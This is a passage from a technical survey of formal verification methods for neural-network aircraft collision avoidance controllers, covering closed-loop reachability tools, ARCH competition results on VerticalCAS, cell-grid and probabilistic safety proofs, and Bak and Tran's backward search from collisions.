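The linear approximation is the weak point of nnenum's verdicts. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that it is accurate because cutting makes the sets small, and they note that the computed sets look like the simulated trajectories. But they give no bound on the error, so the tool might miss an advisory that a slightly different distance or angle would produce. A "safe" verdict is therefore strong evidence here, but not a proof.

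A bound would not be hard to add, at least for the distance. If every point of the set is within $r$ of its centre and at least $\rho_{min}$ from the intruder, then the error of the tangent formula is at most

$$\frac{r^2}{2\rho_{min}}.$$

For a set with a radius of 250 ft whose nearest point is 750 ft from the intruder, this bound is about 42 ft. A tool could make its verdict sound by enlarging the network's inputs by this amount and by similar bounds for the angles and the motion. NNV's functions already return over-approximations, so its verdicts are better justified, though they cover much smaller sets.

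The ten regions of starting states also cover only a tiny part of the possible encounters. Bak and Tran later found collisions by searching backward, but those collisions start outside these regions and assume a one-second control period, so they do not contradict any of the results here.

### A proposed standard test

Tool developers compare their work on shared problems, and for single networks they have used the ten open-loop properties from *Reluplex* since 2017. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposed a closed-loop counterpart at a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. It includes properties to prove, several alternative sets of assumptions about the system, randomly generated test cases and simulation code. Nobody can choose random cases to suit a tool, which is an advantage over the ten hand-picked properties.

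The same workshop, ARCH, runs a yearly competition with a category for neural network controllers. The problem would fit naturally there, but the competition has not adopted it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 problems, unchanged from the year before. The only collision avoidance system among them is VerticalCAS, not ACAS Xu.

### VerticalCAS in the ARCH competition

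Each of the nine networks in VerticalCAS has 100 ReLUs, and the highest score wins. The inputs are the intruder's relative altitude $h$, the ownship's climb rate $\dot h_0$ and the time $\tau$ to loss of horizontal separation. If the pilot accelerates vertically at $a$, the state one second later is

$$h \leftarrow h - \dot h_0 - \tfrac12 a, \qquad \dot h_0 \leftarrow \dot h_0 + a, \qquad \tau \leftarrow \tau - 1.$$

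The pilot has some freedom. After an advisory such as "do not descend", the acceleration can be $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$, where $g$ is 32.2 ft/s², until the climb rate complies. (The competition report gives the target rates of the climb and descent advisories as 1,500 and 2,500 ft/s. This must mean feet per minute, since 1,500 ft/s is faster than sound.)

At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 ft below the ownship, $\tau$ is 25 and the previous advisory is COC. The ownship is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s, and each rate is a separate problem. The task is to show that the aircraft stay more than 100 ft apart in altitude at each of the next ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses. Tools that cannot handle this choice may instead assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the "worst" one, which brings the ownship closest to the intruder.

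Four tools entered the category in 2026, and none offered ready-made support for this problem:

- **CORA** does not support multiple controllers in discrete time, so its developers wrote a separate algorithm. It handled both rules.
- **JuliaReach** also needed a separate algorithm, which always takes the middle acceleration.
- **CROWN-Reach** bounds the nine scores at each decision and checks that only one advisory is possible. It handled both rules and used random simulation to find violations.
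- **immrax** has no result for VerticalCAS. It assumes that the network acts continuously, without separate decisions, and in such a model there is no previous advisory.

The tools gave the same verdict wherever they analysed the same problem, and each verdict took less than half a second. The distances in this table come from the equations above, not from the tools, and assume an ownship that starts 129 ft above the intruder and begins to pull up in the first second.

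| Initial descent | Middle acceleration ($7g/24$) | Worst acceleration ($g/4$) | Strongest acceleration ($g/3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | verified (108.8 ft) | verified (106.1 ft) | 111.5 ft |
| 22.5 ft/s | verified (102.8 ft) | violated (97.7 ft) | 105.5 ft |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated (94.8 ft) | violated (88.7 ft) | 99.5 ft |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated (85.8 ft) | violated (79.4 ft) | 91.8 ft |

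This simple calculation reproduces all eight verdicts without running a neural network. For the two fastest descents, even the strongest acceleration in the model leaves the aircraft less than 100 ft apart. No controller could meet the requirement in those two cases, so the violations are not evidence against the networks.

The competition tests whether the aircraft enter a band of altitudes early in the encounter, so a violation is not a near mid-air collision. The ten seconds end when $\tau$ is 15, when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. Even if they are at nearly the same altitude then, they have time to climb or descend again.

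The problem is also a limited test of switching. CROWN-Reach verified its three cases by showing that one advisory applied to the entire set at every decision. The active network may change between decisions, but the set never branches, because the starting set is only 4 ft high and has a single climb rate. A larger range of altitudes, with all three accelerations allowed at each step, would be a much harder test. Even a single sequence of advisories allows up to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences of accelerations.

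Fixing the acceleration also leaves part of the original question unanswered. A violation under either rule refutes the requirement, because the pilot could make those choices. For the slowest descent, the tools showed safety only under the two rules. The "worst" rule is based on only the next second. It may not be the worst over ten seconds, because a different choice now could lead to a different advisory later.

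*ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) used the same starting states and rules but had different results. JuliaReach only simulated the system at that time, while NNV classified it as unsafe for all four descents under both rules. NNV's results for 19.5 ft/s contradict the 2026 proofs and may be false alarms caused by over-approximation. The equations support the newer verdict.

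NNV took part again in 2025, when five tools worked on the 12 problems (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). NNV did not enter in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues found that the four tools that returned solved essentially the same problems as before. All of these analyses stop after ten seconds. Proofs about VerticalCAS for unlimited time use invariants instead.

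### Turning the loop into one set of equations

The vertical system's motion is linear once the acceleration is fixed, so the whole problem can also be written as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues cite it as one of two earlier closed-loop verifications of VerticalCAS.

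The whole numbers represent the ReLUs. Suppose a unit's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. A variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1 says whether the unit is active, and four constraints fix its output $y$:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $y = z$. If $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $y = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. The four constraints together therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

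Switching fits into the same format. For each advisory $a$, another variable $\delta_a$ is 1 if the controller issues it. Exactly one of the nine equals 1, and for a large enough constant $M$ the constraints

$$y_a \ge y_b - M(1 - \delta_a) \quad \text{for every other advisory } b$$

ensure that the chosen advisory has the highest score. At the next step, the same variables determine which network's scores count. The pilot's choice among three accelerations needs a few more variables of this kind.

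A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints and put the two aircraft within 100 ft of each other in altitude. Any values it finds describe a concrete violation, with the starting state, the advisories and the pilot's choices. If there are none, the system is safe for that number of steps. Apart from rounding errors, the method is therefore both sound and complete, which is not true of boxes or NNV's over-approximations.

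Its weakness is the size of the problem it produces, because the first decision needs only the network for COC but each later one may use any of the nine. Ten decisions need up to 8,200 ReLU variables, and in the worst case the solver has to try an exponential number of combinations. One could instead solve a separate, smaller problem for each sequence of advisories, but the number of sequences can also grow exponentially. VENMAS, which uses the same kind of encoding, ran into this scaling problem in tests by Clavière and colleagues.

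### Recent verifiers and switching controllers

Newer closed-loop verifiers have made the most progress on systems with one network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that joins the controller and the aircraft's or vehicle's motion at every time step into one large graph. It computes linear bounds in terms of the starting state, which preserves information about how variables at different times depend on each other. If the bounds are too loose to prove a property, CLIPPER can split a ReLU's range or the set of states at any step. In a test with a fixed number of splits, allowing splits at later steps made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

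CLIPPER handled 10 of 12 test cases from the 2025 competition. It was between 3.5 and 1,000 times faster than two tools based on mixed-integer programs, which supported only four of the cases. VerticalCAS is not among the 12. The method could probably handle it by also splitting on the advisory, but the graph would need a way to select the network at each step.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compute, for each state, the smallest margin to failure along the worst trajectory that starts there. If this margin is positive, every trajectory from that state avoids failure up to the time horizon, even with the worst permitted errors in the controller's estimate of the state. For a neural network controller, they use existing verification tools to bound its possible outputs at each state, which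 keeps the result sound but can make it pessimistic.

Such sensor errors matter for collision avoidance, and most studies of ACAS Xu leave them out. But the controller in this framework is a fixed function of the current state estimate, with no memory of its last output. The examples are a taxiing aircraft and a rover. An extension to ACAS Xu would need a separate value for each previous advisory and a rule for moving between them once per second.

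The closed-loop verifiers of 2025 and 2026 only partly cover switching controllers. Three have results for VerticalCAS, but only for small starting sets and a fixed rule for the pilot, and two of them needed an algorithm written for the purpose. The papers on these tools report no results for the ACAS Xu loop.

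## Dividing the whole state space into cells

The tools described so far follow chosen groups of encounters forward in time. Julian and Kochenderfer instead aim to cover every encounter within sensor range by dividing the whole state space into a fixed grid of cells. This turns the continuous problem into a search through a finite graph, which a computer can finish no matter how often the controller switches networks.

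### From a grid to a graph

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the ranges of all state variables into small intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell $c$.
2. For each cell $c$ and each previous advisory $p$, use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network for $p$ could issue somewhere in $c$. Call this set $A(c,p)$.
3. For each cell $c$ and advisory $a$, compute a region $R(c,a)$ that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
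4. Start from the pairs of cell and previous advisory in which an encounter can begin, and keep adding successors by the rule

$$(c,p) \to (c',a) \quad\text{if}\quad a \in A(c,p) \ \text{ and } \ c' \cap R(c,a) \neq \varnothing.$$

The search fails if it reaches an NMAC cell and succeeds if the set of reachable pairs stops changing first. Each second has its own layer of cells while $\tau$ counts down, but $\tau$ stays at 0 once it gets there. If the set of reachable pairs is then the same for two successive seconds, it stays the same at every later second, so the proof holds for unlimited time. The set could in principle cycle forever without settling, but it settled in all of Julian and Kochenderfer's collision avoidance experiments.

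In step 2, the verifier checks whether each advisory has the best score at any point in the cell. Comparing scores at the same point rules out advisories that would appear possible only because each score was bounded separately. The imprecision comes from step 4, where the search treats an advisory that is possible anywhere in a cell as possible everywhere in that cell.

### Three cells and two advisories

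An invented controller illustrates the whole procedure. Its state is the distance to the intruder, divided into three cells: *far* (3,000 ft or more), *near* (500 to 3,000 ft) and *collision* (below 500 ft). Under COC the distance shrinks by 400 ft per second, and under a turn (T) it grows at the same rate. The controller has two networks, one for each previous advisory.

From *far*, COC leads to distances of 2,600 ft or more, which overlap *far* and *near*. From *near*, it leads to distances of 100 to 2,600 ft, which overlap *near* and *collision*. From *far*, a turn leads only to *far*. From *near*, it leads to distances of 900 to 3,400 ft, which overlap *near* and *far*. Suppose the verifier finds the advisories in the third column below.

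| Cell | Previous advisory | Possible advisories | Next pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | COC | COC | (far, COC), (near, COC) |
| near | COC | T | (near, T), (far, T) |
| near | T | T | (near, T), (far, T) |
| far | T | COC, T | (far, COC), (near, COC), (far, T) |

The search starts at (far, COC) and adds (near, COC), which leads to (near, T) and (far, T). All their successors are already on the list, so the search ends with four pairs and no collision. This proves that the controller is safe for any length of time, and the proof took eight verifier queries (two cells × two networks × two advisories).

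Suppose that the network for a previous T also issues COC in a thin strip of *near*, from 2,900 to 3,000 ft. This is harmless, because the distance falls to no less than 2,500 ft before the controller turns again. But the search applies COC to the whole cell, including states where the aircraft are 600 ft apart, and reports a collision. Splitting *near* at 2,000 ft removes this false alarm. The strip is then in the outer part, where COC brings the aircraft no closer than 1,600 ft, and in the inner part both networks always command a turn. The extra cell adds four questions.

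### What the grid saves and what it costs

Switching between networks adds little computation because the verifier examines each network once per cell, regardless of the sequence of advisories that might lead there. Five advisories allow $5^{80}$ possible sequences over 80 seconds, but the search doesn't need to distinguish histories that end in the same cell with the same previous advisory. HorizontalCAS needs 74.1 million cells, so there are at most about 370 million pairs of cell and previous advisory at any given second.

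The first drawback is the number of cells, which multiplies with each new state variable. HorizontalCAS avoids two state variables by fixing both aircraft's speeds. Covering the speed ranges of ACAS Xu would bring back the factor of 132 mentioned earlier, even before accounting for its larger networks.

The other drawback is false transitions, which accumulate. The horizontal grid divides the relative heading $\psi$ into steps of one degree. Suppose $\psi$ is between 30 and 31 degrees and the ownship turns left at 1.5 degrees per second. A second later, $\psi$ is between 28.5 and 29.5 degrees. This range overlaps two cells, so the search continues with all headings from 28 to 30 degrees. The search covers three cells after two seconds and eleven after ten, although the true range is still one degree wide. As a result, while the ownship turns, an intruder flying straight behaves in the graph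 as if it could turn by half a degree per second in either direction.

Tighter motion bounds limit this growth. In VerticalCAS, a pilot who accelerates harder gains more height and also ends the second with a higher climb rate. Bounding the two results separately loses this link, so Julian and Kochenderfer added a combination of the relative altitude $h$ and the climb rate $\dot h_0$ in which the acceleration cancels:

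$$2h' + \dot h_0' = 2h - \dot h_0.$$

The extra bound cuts two corners off the rectangle of possible next states. The horizontal motion has no such bound, so the method bounds each term of the equations separately and then rotates the result to follow the ownship's heading, which leaves a looser region.

### VerticalCAS: how freely may the pilot accelerate?

Julian and Kochenderfer first applied the method to a version of VerticalCAS with 20 units per hidden layer. They used 3.65 million cells, a total that covers all nine previous advisories, and checking nine possible advisories in each cell took 32.8 million Reluplex queries and 175 CPU-hours. In the later study, they used ReluVal on slightly larger networks and needed 52.5 million queries but only 5.54 CPU-hours, about a fiftieth of the time per query. There was a similar difference earlier on the mountain car, where ReluVal took 73 seconds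 and Reluplex almost 16 hours.

The later grid has 653,600 cells, made from 380 intervals of altitude, 43 of climb rate and 40 of $\tau$. The altitude intervals are narrowest around zero, where the danger is greatest. The intruder flies level throughout. Encounters begin 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation, at any relative altitude up to 3,000 ft and any climb or descent rate up to 2,500 ft per minute. At every later second, the analysis also adds intruders at the upper and lower edges of the grid, since one could come into range from above or below with less than 40 seconds left.

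A proof must hold for every acceleration the model allows, however improbable, so the allowed range matters a great deal. Julian and Kochenderfer described it with a tolerance $\delta$. After COC the pilot may accelerate by up to $3+\delta$ ft/s² in either direction. After an ordinary climb or descent advisory, the acceleration is within $\delta$ of 12.2 ft/s² in the advised direction, and after a strengthened one within $\delta$ of 13.4 ft/s². They then raised $\delta$ until the proof failed:

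| $\delta$ (ft/s²) | Least vertical separation at $\tau = 0$ (ft) | Least separation once the set settles (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | yes |
| 1 | 375 | 530 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | yes |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | – | no |

With $\delta = 0$, the reachable set settles 29 seconds after $\tau$ reaches 0. These extra seconds matter because two aircraft on the same course at the same speed can stay close horizontally for a long time, separated only by altitude.

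The tolerance of 5 ft/s² covers every acceleration that the designers' model allows after a climb or descent advisory. It falls short only after COC, where the model allows accelerations up to 10.7 ft/s² and the proof covers only those up to 8 ft/s². The failure at 6 ft/s² doesn't show that the aircraft can collide, because false transitions may have produced the 12 ft. The tolerance at which the proof fails also depends on the networks and the grid. In the earlier study, allowing up to half the acceleration of gravity (16.1 ft/s²) broke the guarantee, whereas the later proof holds with accelerations above 17 ft/s².

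### HorizontalCAS: a proof with little slack

The horizontal system required 14.8 billion ReluVal queries, one for each combination of cell, network and advisory, which took 227 CPU-hours. Bak and Tran quote this runtime for comparison with their backward search, which returned a result for the same pair of speeds on larger networks in about a minute.

The starting encounters include every intruder position and heading on the grid with 80 seconds left until loss of vertical separation, and new intruders enter at the edge of the sensor range at every later second. In the reachable set, an empty zone opens around the ownship as $\tau$ falls. The set settles 115 seconds after $\tau$ reaches 0, with a proved separation of 1,046 ft.

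The assumptions about the motion are much narrower. The intruder flies exactly straight, COC means flying straight, and a strong turn is exactly 3.5 degrees per second, which is above the midpoint of the 2 to 4 degree range that the designers used to compute the table. $\tau$ must also fall by exactly one each second, so the proof does not cover an intruder that is already close when it begins to descend towards the ownship's altitude.

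Relaxing both aircraft's turn rates even slightly made an NMAC reachable. Only retrained networks that alert more often tolerated a relaxation of 0.2 degrees per second. The grid itself can add more than this during a turn, up to 0.5 degrees per second, so finer cells might extend the guarantee without changing the controller.

The ownship's small speed advantage (200 ft/s against the intruder's 185) also matters. In initial tests with equal speeds, Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety, because false transitions brought the intruder closer than it could really come. More generally, they note that an intruder that can manoeuvre at least as well as the ownship can chase it into an NMAC, so no method could prove safety in that case.

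They also asked how late the system may start to react, for example because it is busy avoiding another aircraft. If the ownship flies straight for $t$ seconds, it ends up $v_{own}t$ further ahead. An intruder that is no faster can cover at most the same distance in any direction. It therefore stays at least $d$ feet from the ownship's position at that moment if it starts outside the circle

$$(x - v_{own}t)^2 + y^2 = (v_{own}t + d)^2,$$

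where $x$ is its distance ahead and $y$ its distance to the side. With $d$ = 2,000 ft, the proof succeeded for intruders starting outside the circle for $t = 24$ seconds and failed for $t = 20$. Straight ahead, these circles reach 11,600 ft and 10,000 ft. The advice at greater distances therefore isn't needed for safety, and a coarser grid might do there.

### Pilots who react late and sensors that err

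With a delay of up to three seconds, the pilot may be following any of the last three advisories, so the pair $(c,p)$ becomes $(c; p_1, p_2, p_3)$, which records all three. The network for the latest advisory, $p_3$, still determines the new advisory $a$. The next cell can be any that the aircraft could reach under an advisory the pilot might be following, and the advisory history then becomes $(p_2, p_3, a)$.

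For VerticalCAS, this raises the maximum at each second from about 147,000 pairs of cell and advisory to 11.9 million pairs of cell and advisory history. The number of network queries doesn't grow, because the verifier's results depend only on the cell and the latest advisory. In the horizontal system, a three-second delay would produce up to 9.3 billion combinations at each second. Julian and Kochenderfer report results with pilot delay only for VerticalCAS.

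With a three-second delay and $\delta = 0$, many NMAC states became reachable through the repeated reversals described earlier. A rule against reversing more than once made those states unreachable. The delay model is harsh because the pilot can switch every second between following the newest advisory and following an outdated one. A pilot who is always exactly three seconds late could make fewer sequences of responses, so this result doesn't show whether that pilot could also reach an NMAC.

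Because of sensor error, an aircraft in one cell can receive the advisory meant for a neighbouring one. To allow for position estimates that are off by up to 5% of the distance, Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each cell by that amount before determining which advisories are possible. They left the motion calculation unchanged. At a distance of 10,000 ft, the margin is 500 ft on every side, equal to the NMAC radius. The enlarged cells contain more decision boundaries, and ReluVal took about a hundred times longer.

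HorizontalCAS failed this test because the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. Smaller cells alone would help only to a point, because the 5% margin does not shrink with them. The search also lets the error change freely from one second to the next. Real sensor errors often persist, and a steady error would be less likely to make the advice flip back and forth.

### What happens between two checks?

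Clavière and colleagues object that this work explores the entire state space, although not all states are reachable. They also object, as already mentioned, that checking only at discrete instants isn't totally sound. They cite the later study, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, and describe it as an analysis of ACAS Xu, though it analyzes VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS.

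The first objection is correct that the algorithm checks for an NMAC once per second. Whether this undermines the published results depends on how far the aircraft can move in a second and how much separation the proof leaves.

In HorizontalCAS the aircraft approach each other at 385 ft/s at most. Two successive relative positions are therefore no more than 385 ft apart, and each is at least 1,046 ft from the ownship. A straight line between them comes no closer than

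$$\sqrt{1046^2 - 192.5^2} \approx 1{,}028 \text{ ft},$$

and the ownship's turn bends the path by less than 2 ft. The guarantee for $\delta = 0$ therefore holds between the checks too. At the closing speed of up to 1,300 ft/s in Clavière and colleagues' own experiment, a proof with one check per second would need a separation of about 820 ft at each check.

For VerticalCAS, a similar calculation uses the acceleration. Over one second, the altitude difference can fall below the smaller of its two checked values by at most an eighth of the greatest acceleration, which is 2.3 ft for $\delta = 5$. Separations of 200 ft or more would still be well above the required 100 ft, but the 101 ft in the table could fall about a foot below it. Checking against a limit of 103 ft instead would ensure at least 100 ft between checks. Bak and Tran, who also check once per second, mention a general remedy of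 this kind, enlarging the starting set enough to cover the motion between checks.

The second objection holds for the experiments more than for the method. The search follows only cells it has reached, but Julian and Kochenderfer computed the possible advisories for all cells and all networks beforehand, which was most of the work in the horizontal case. They could have run the verifier on a cell only when the search reached it. How much time that would save is unclear, because HorizontalCAS encounters can start in any cell. Computing the advisories in advance also lets one set of queries serve every value of $\delta$, every starting set and every pilot delay, because the networks' possible advisories in each cell don't depend on the aircraft's motion.

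A more serious weakness is that a failed search yields no counterexample. Each step in a path through the graph may be possible from somewhere in its cell even though no single aircraft could fly all the steps in order.

### From yes or no to a probability

A yes-or-no analysis also treats all reachable collisions alike. If an NMAC requires the pilot to choose the worst acceleration forty times in a row, the verdict is still "not proved safe". Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, keep the cells but compute an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC from each one. (The lead author is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

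Suppose that the motion in one second has several possible outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and that outcome $i$ could lead from cell $c$ under advisory $a$ to any cell in a set $C_i(c,a)$. With $A_c$ for the possible advisories in the cell, the bound is

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(c,a)} P(c'),$$

and $P(c) = 1$ for every NMAC cell. The cells here include the previous advisory. The formula takes the worst possible advisory and, for each outcome, the worst cell it could lead to. The true probability from any point in the cell can therefore be no higher.

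Coarse cells make this bound useless, as the three-cell controller shows. Suppose the pilot turns the wrong way 10% of the time, so that the distance shrinks by 400 ft instead of growing. A wrong turn from *near* might lead to *collision*, so the formula assigns the full 10% to that cell. A correct turn might leave the aircraft in *near*, where it faces the same risk a second later. Over 40 seconds the bound becomes $1 - 0.9^{40}$, or 98.5%. But an aircraft that starts 2,600 ft away would need at least six wrong turns to get within 500 ft, and the chance of six in a row is one in a million.

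Katz and colleagues begin with one cell that covers the whole state space and split any cell in which more than one advisory is possible. Before calling ReluVal on a cell, they run the network at its corners. If the corners receive different advisories, they split the cell without calling ReluVal. This method took 656 seconds for the full problem, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

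While computing the probabilities, they split further. If the cells that one outcome could lead to have very different bounds, the worst of them says little about the rest, and a smaller starting cell narrows the spread. They tested this with an intruder that always descends at 90 ft/s:

| Cells split when | Final number of cells | Time (s) | Bound on the NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| several advisories are possible | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
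| also when the spread exceeds 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| the same, with a limit of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| the same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| also when the advisories differ in risk by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Dividing the state space along decision boundaries does not improve the bound here until the method also refines the motion. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have contained 236 million of them.

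The full analysis includes the intruder's vertical rate, which the yes-or-no proofs left out by assuming the intruder flies level. Every second, the intruder accelerates up, down or not at all, with equal probability. To model a short delay, the ownship follows the previous advisory instead of the current one. After a climb or descent advisory, it accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. A yes-or-no analysis would be very unlikely to succeed under these assumptions, because the ownship could respond wrongly every time.

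After ten days on nine processor cores, the bound was 4.73% for two aircraft in level flight with 40 seconds left, and 6.05% over all starting states. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast, the ownship at about 100 ft/s and the intruder at about 78 ft/s, with the intruder about 660 ft below. Katz and colleagues compared slices of the result with 1,000 simulations per starting point and with a calculation for the original table. The bound was never lower than either and stayed fairly close to both, so most of the remaining risk probably comes from the assumptions about the pilot and intruder rather than the grid. The analysis also revealed an error in the ranges used to generate the networks.

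These percentages apply to an encounter in which the aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 40 seconds, from the least favourable starting state, so they are not accident rates. Aviation requirements are usually stated per hour of flight, such as the limit of $10^{-9}$ for catastrophic failures that Clavière and colleagues quote. Comparing the percentages with such a limit would require knowing how often these encounters occur and how often an NMAC becomes a collision.

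The guarantee also depends on the model's probabilities, and the model draws the pilot's response each second independently of the last. It therefore puts the probability of a pilot going the wrong way for ten seconds in a row at about one in ten million. But a pilot who has misread an advisory may well keep going the wrong way for several seconds, so the true risk could be above the bound. The model could account for this by recording in each cell whether the pilot is currently in error, which would roughly double the number of cells.

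## Searching backward from collisions

When a forward analysis fails to prove safety, it doesn't show whether the aircraft can really collide. Bak and Tran instead start from every possible collision and work backward, second by second, to find which earlier states could have led to it. If every backward path ends before reaching the edge of sensor range, the collision can't happen. If a path does reach the edge, an ordinary simulation from the state found there can confirm the collision.

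The aircraft's motion is easy to reverse because it is linear while the advisory stays fixed. The neural network is harder to reverse because the inputs that produce a given advisory can form a complicated region. Bak and Tran avoid this problem by changing the controller slightly, so that it rounds the aircraft state to a grid before the network runs.

### Checking a network by running it

The rounding comes from work on single decisions. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, started from the fact that the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs and learned from a table with finitely many entries. They placed a rounding layer in front of the network. For an input $x$ with grid spacing $s$ and offset $b$, the layer computes

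$$q(x) = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x-b}{s}\right) s + b.$$

The network then receives only finitely many different inputs, and anyone can check a property by running it on each of them.

The developers of ACAS Xu could not release the original table for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard extended HorizontalCAS to four speeds for each aircraft and trained two networks of their own. Their grid has 860,672 points, covering 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and 16 pairs of speeds. Running the larger network on all of them took 0.866 seconds. The open-loop property $\phi_9$ concerns only 60 of these points, and checking it took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, which analyzes the network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check the same property without rounding.

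Enumeration works for any kind of network because it uses only the network's outputs. It also avoids the problem of floating-point errors in the verifier, provided the check runs the same code as the aircraft. The result applies only to the network with its rounding layer. Jia and Rinard consider the resulting loss of accuracy acceptable because the original table also used the nearest grid point.

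Bak and Tran adapted the idea to the closed loop by rounding the state instead of the network's inputs. They round the relative position, the ownship's heading and the two speeds, then compute the distance and angles from the rounded values. This *state quantisation* gives every cell straight edges in position space, so the analysis can cut star sets exactly along them. Rounding $\rho$ and $\theta$ would have made the cells curved segments of rings.

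Rounding positions distorts the angles most when the intruder is close. With cells 250 ft wide, the rounded position can be up to 177 ft from the true one. That changes $\theta$ by at most 0.2 degrees at 60,000 ft but by up to 10 degrees at 1,000 ft.

### One second back

The controller receives only relative positions and headings, so Bak and Tran can place the intruder at the origin and have it fly due east at the moment of the collision. Suppose the ownship is then at $p'$ with velocity $v'$, and has been turning at $c$ radians per second. One second earlier, its velocity and position were

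$$v = \begin{pmatrix}\cos c & \sin c\\ -\sin c & \cos c\end{pmatrix} v', \qquad
p = p' - \frac{1}{c}\begin{pmatrix}\sin c & 1-\cos c\\ -(1-\cos c) & \sin c\end{pmatrix} v'.$$

If the ownship was flying straight, this reduces to $p = p' - v'$, so the intruder was one second's flight further west. Together, these formulas give the matrix $e^{-A_c}$, the inverse of the matrix that advances the aircraft by one second.

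In one example collision, the ownship is 400 ft north of the intruder and flying north at 200 ft/s after one second of strong right (SR), and the intruder's speed is 1,000 ft/s. The origin is the intruder's position at the collision. One second earlier, the ownship was about 200 ft north and 5 ft east of the origin, pointing 3 degrees to the left of north. The intruder was 1,000 ft west of the origin, so the aircraft were 1,025 ft apart.

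This state could have led to the collision only if the controller advised SR there. Which network made that decision depends on the advisory before it, which is still unknown, so the search has to try all five. The full procedure, called *backreachability*, does this for sets of states:

1. **Divide the collisions into pieces.** Each piece covers a small range of positions, headings and speeds. Bak and Tran pair it with one of the five advisories as the last one followed, and with one of two vertical cases: $\tau$ is 0 throughout, or it counts down and reaches 0 at the collision.
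2. **Go back one second.** Multiply the whole piece by the inverse matrix for its advisory. If $\tau$ counts down, add 1 to it.
3. **Choose an earlier advisory.** Repeat the remaining steps for each of the five possibilities. Each one, together with $\tau$, determines a network.
4. **Run that network.** Find every grid cell that overlaps the predecessor set, and run the network on the rounded state of each cell.
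5. **Keep the matches.** Discard the cells where the output differs from the advisory that the ownship then followed.
6. **Stop or continue.** If a matching cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, report a path to a collision. If every cell matches, return to step 2 with the whole set. If only some match, cut the set along the cell edges and return with each matching part. If none match, this branch ends.

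In an illustration by Bak and Tran, a predecessor set overlaps nine cells, and the network gives the required advisory in eight of them. The search continues with a separate piece for each of those eight cells. Bak and Tran note that three star sets would be enough to represent the same region, but one would not, because a star set must be convex and the region is not.

Unlike the forward search through cells, this procedure never expands a set to fill the cells it touches, so the aircraft's motion adds no impossible states, however far back the search goes. The 1.5-degree heading grid also fits the turn rates exactly, since a weak turn shifts the heading by one cell per second and a strong turn by two.

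The sets still spread out as the search moves backward in time. If the intruder's speed is known only to within a 100 ft/s range, its possible positions a minute before the collision span 6,000 ft. The star set records which speed belongs to which position, but it may overlap many cells and need many cuts. Using narrower speed ranges makes each search easier but requires more searches.

The search starts from sets that are slightly too large. Four squares with sides of 500 ft cover the collision circle, and their outer corners are 707 ft from the intruder. A range of speeds and headings forms a region with curved edges when plotted by velocity components, so Bak and Tran enclose it in a five-sided shape. At 1,200 ft/s, with headings 1.5 degrees apart, this shape includes speeds only about 0.1 ft/s too high. A reported path may therefore end just outside the collision circle, and replaying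 it in a simulator shows whether it does.

### Two theorems about different controllers

Bak and Tran's soundness theorem states that the rounded system is safe if the search from every piece ends without finding a path. The proof is by contradiction. If the search had missed a collision, the last state of that encounter would lie in one of the pieces, since they cover all collisions. The state a second earlier would lie in the predecessor set, and its cell would pass the network check because the controller did issue the advisory being checked. The search would therefore keep this state and, by the same argument, every earlier one, so it would eventually have reached the start of the encounter and reported the path.

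When the search of the rounded system finds a path, Bak and Tran simulate the original controller from a point in the middle of the set of starting states. If no collision occurs, they halve one of the three grid spacings and search again. By the completeness theorem, this process ends either with a proof for the rounded system or with a collision in the original system.

The proof mainly deals with collisions that survive small changes, where a whole ball of starting states receives the same advisories and ends in an NMAC. The product of the matrices for the individual seconds is invertible, so it maps the ball to an ellipsoid with non-zero volume. Once the grid is fine enough, one of the pieces lies inside this ellipsoid, and tracing it back leads into the ball. For collisions that don't survive small changes, the proof relies on refining the grid down to the precision of 32-bit numbers,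 which Bak and Tran admit is less practical.

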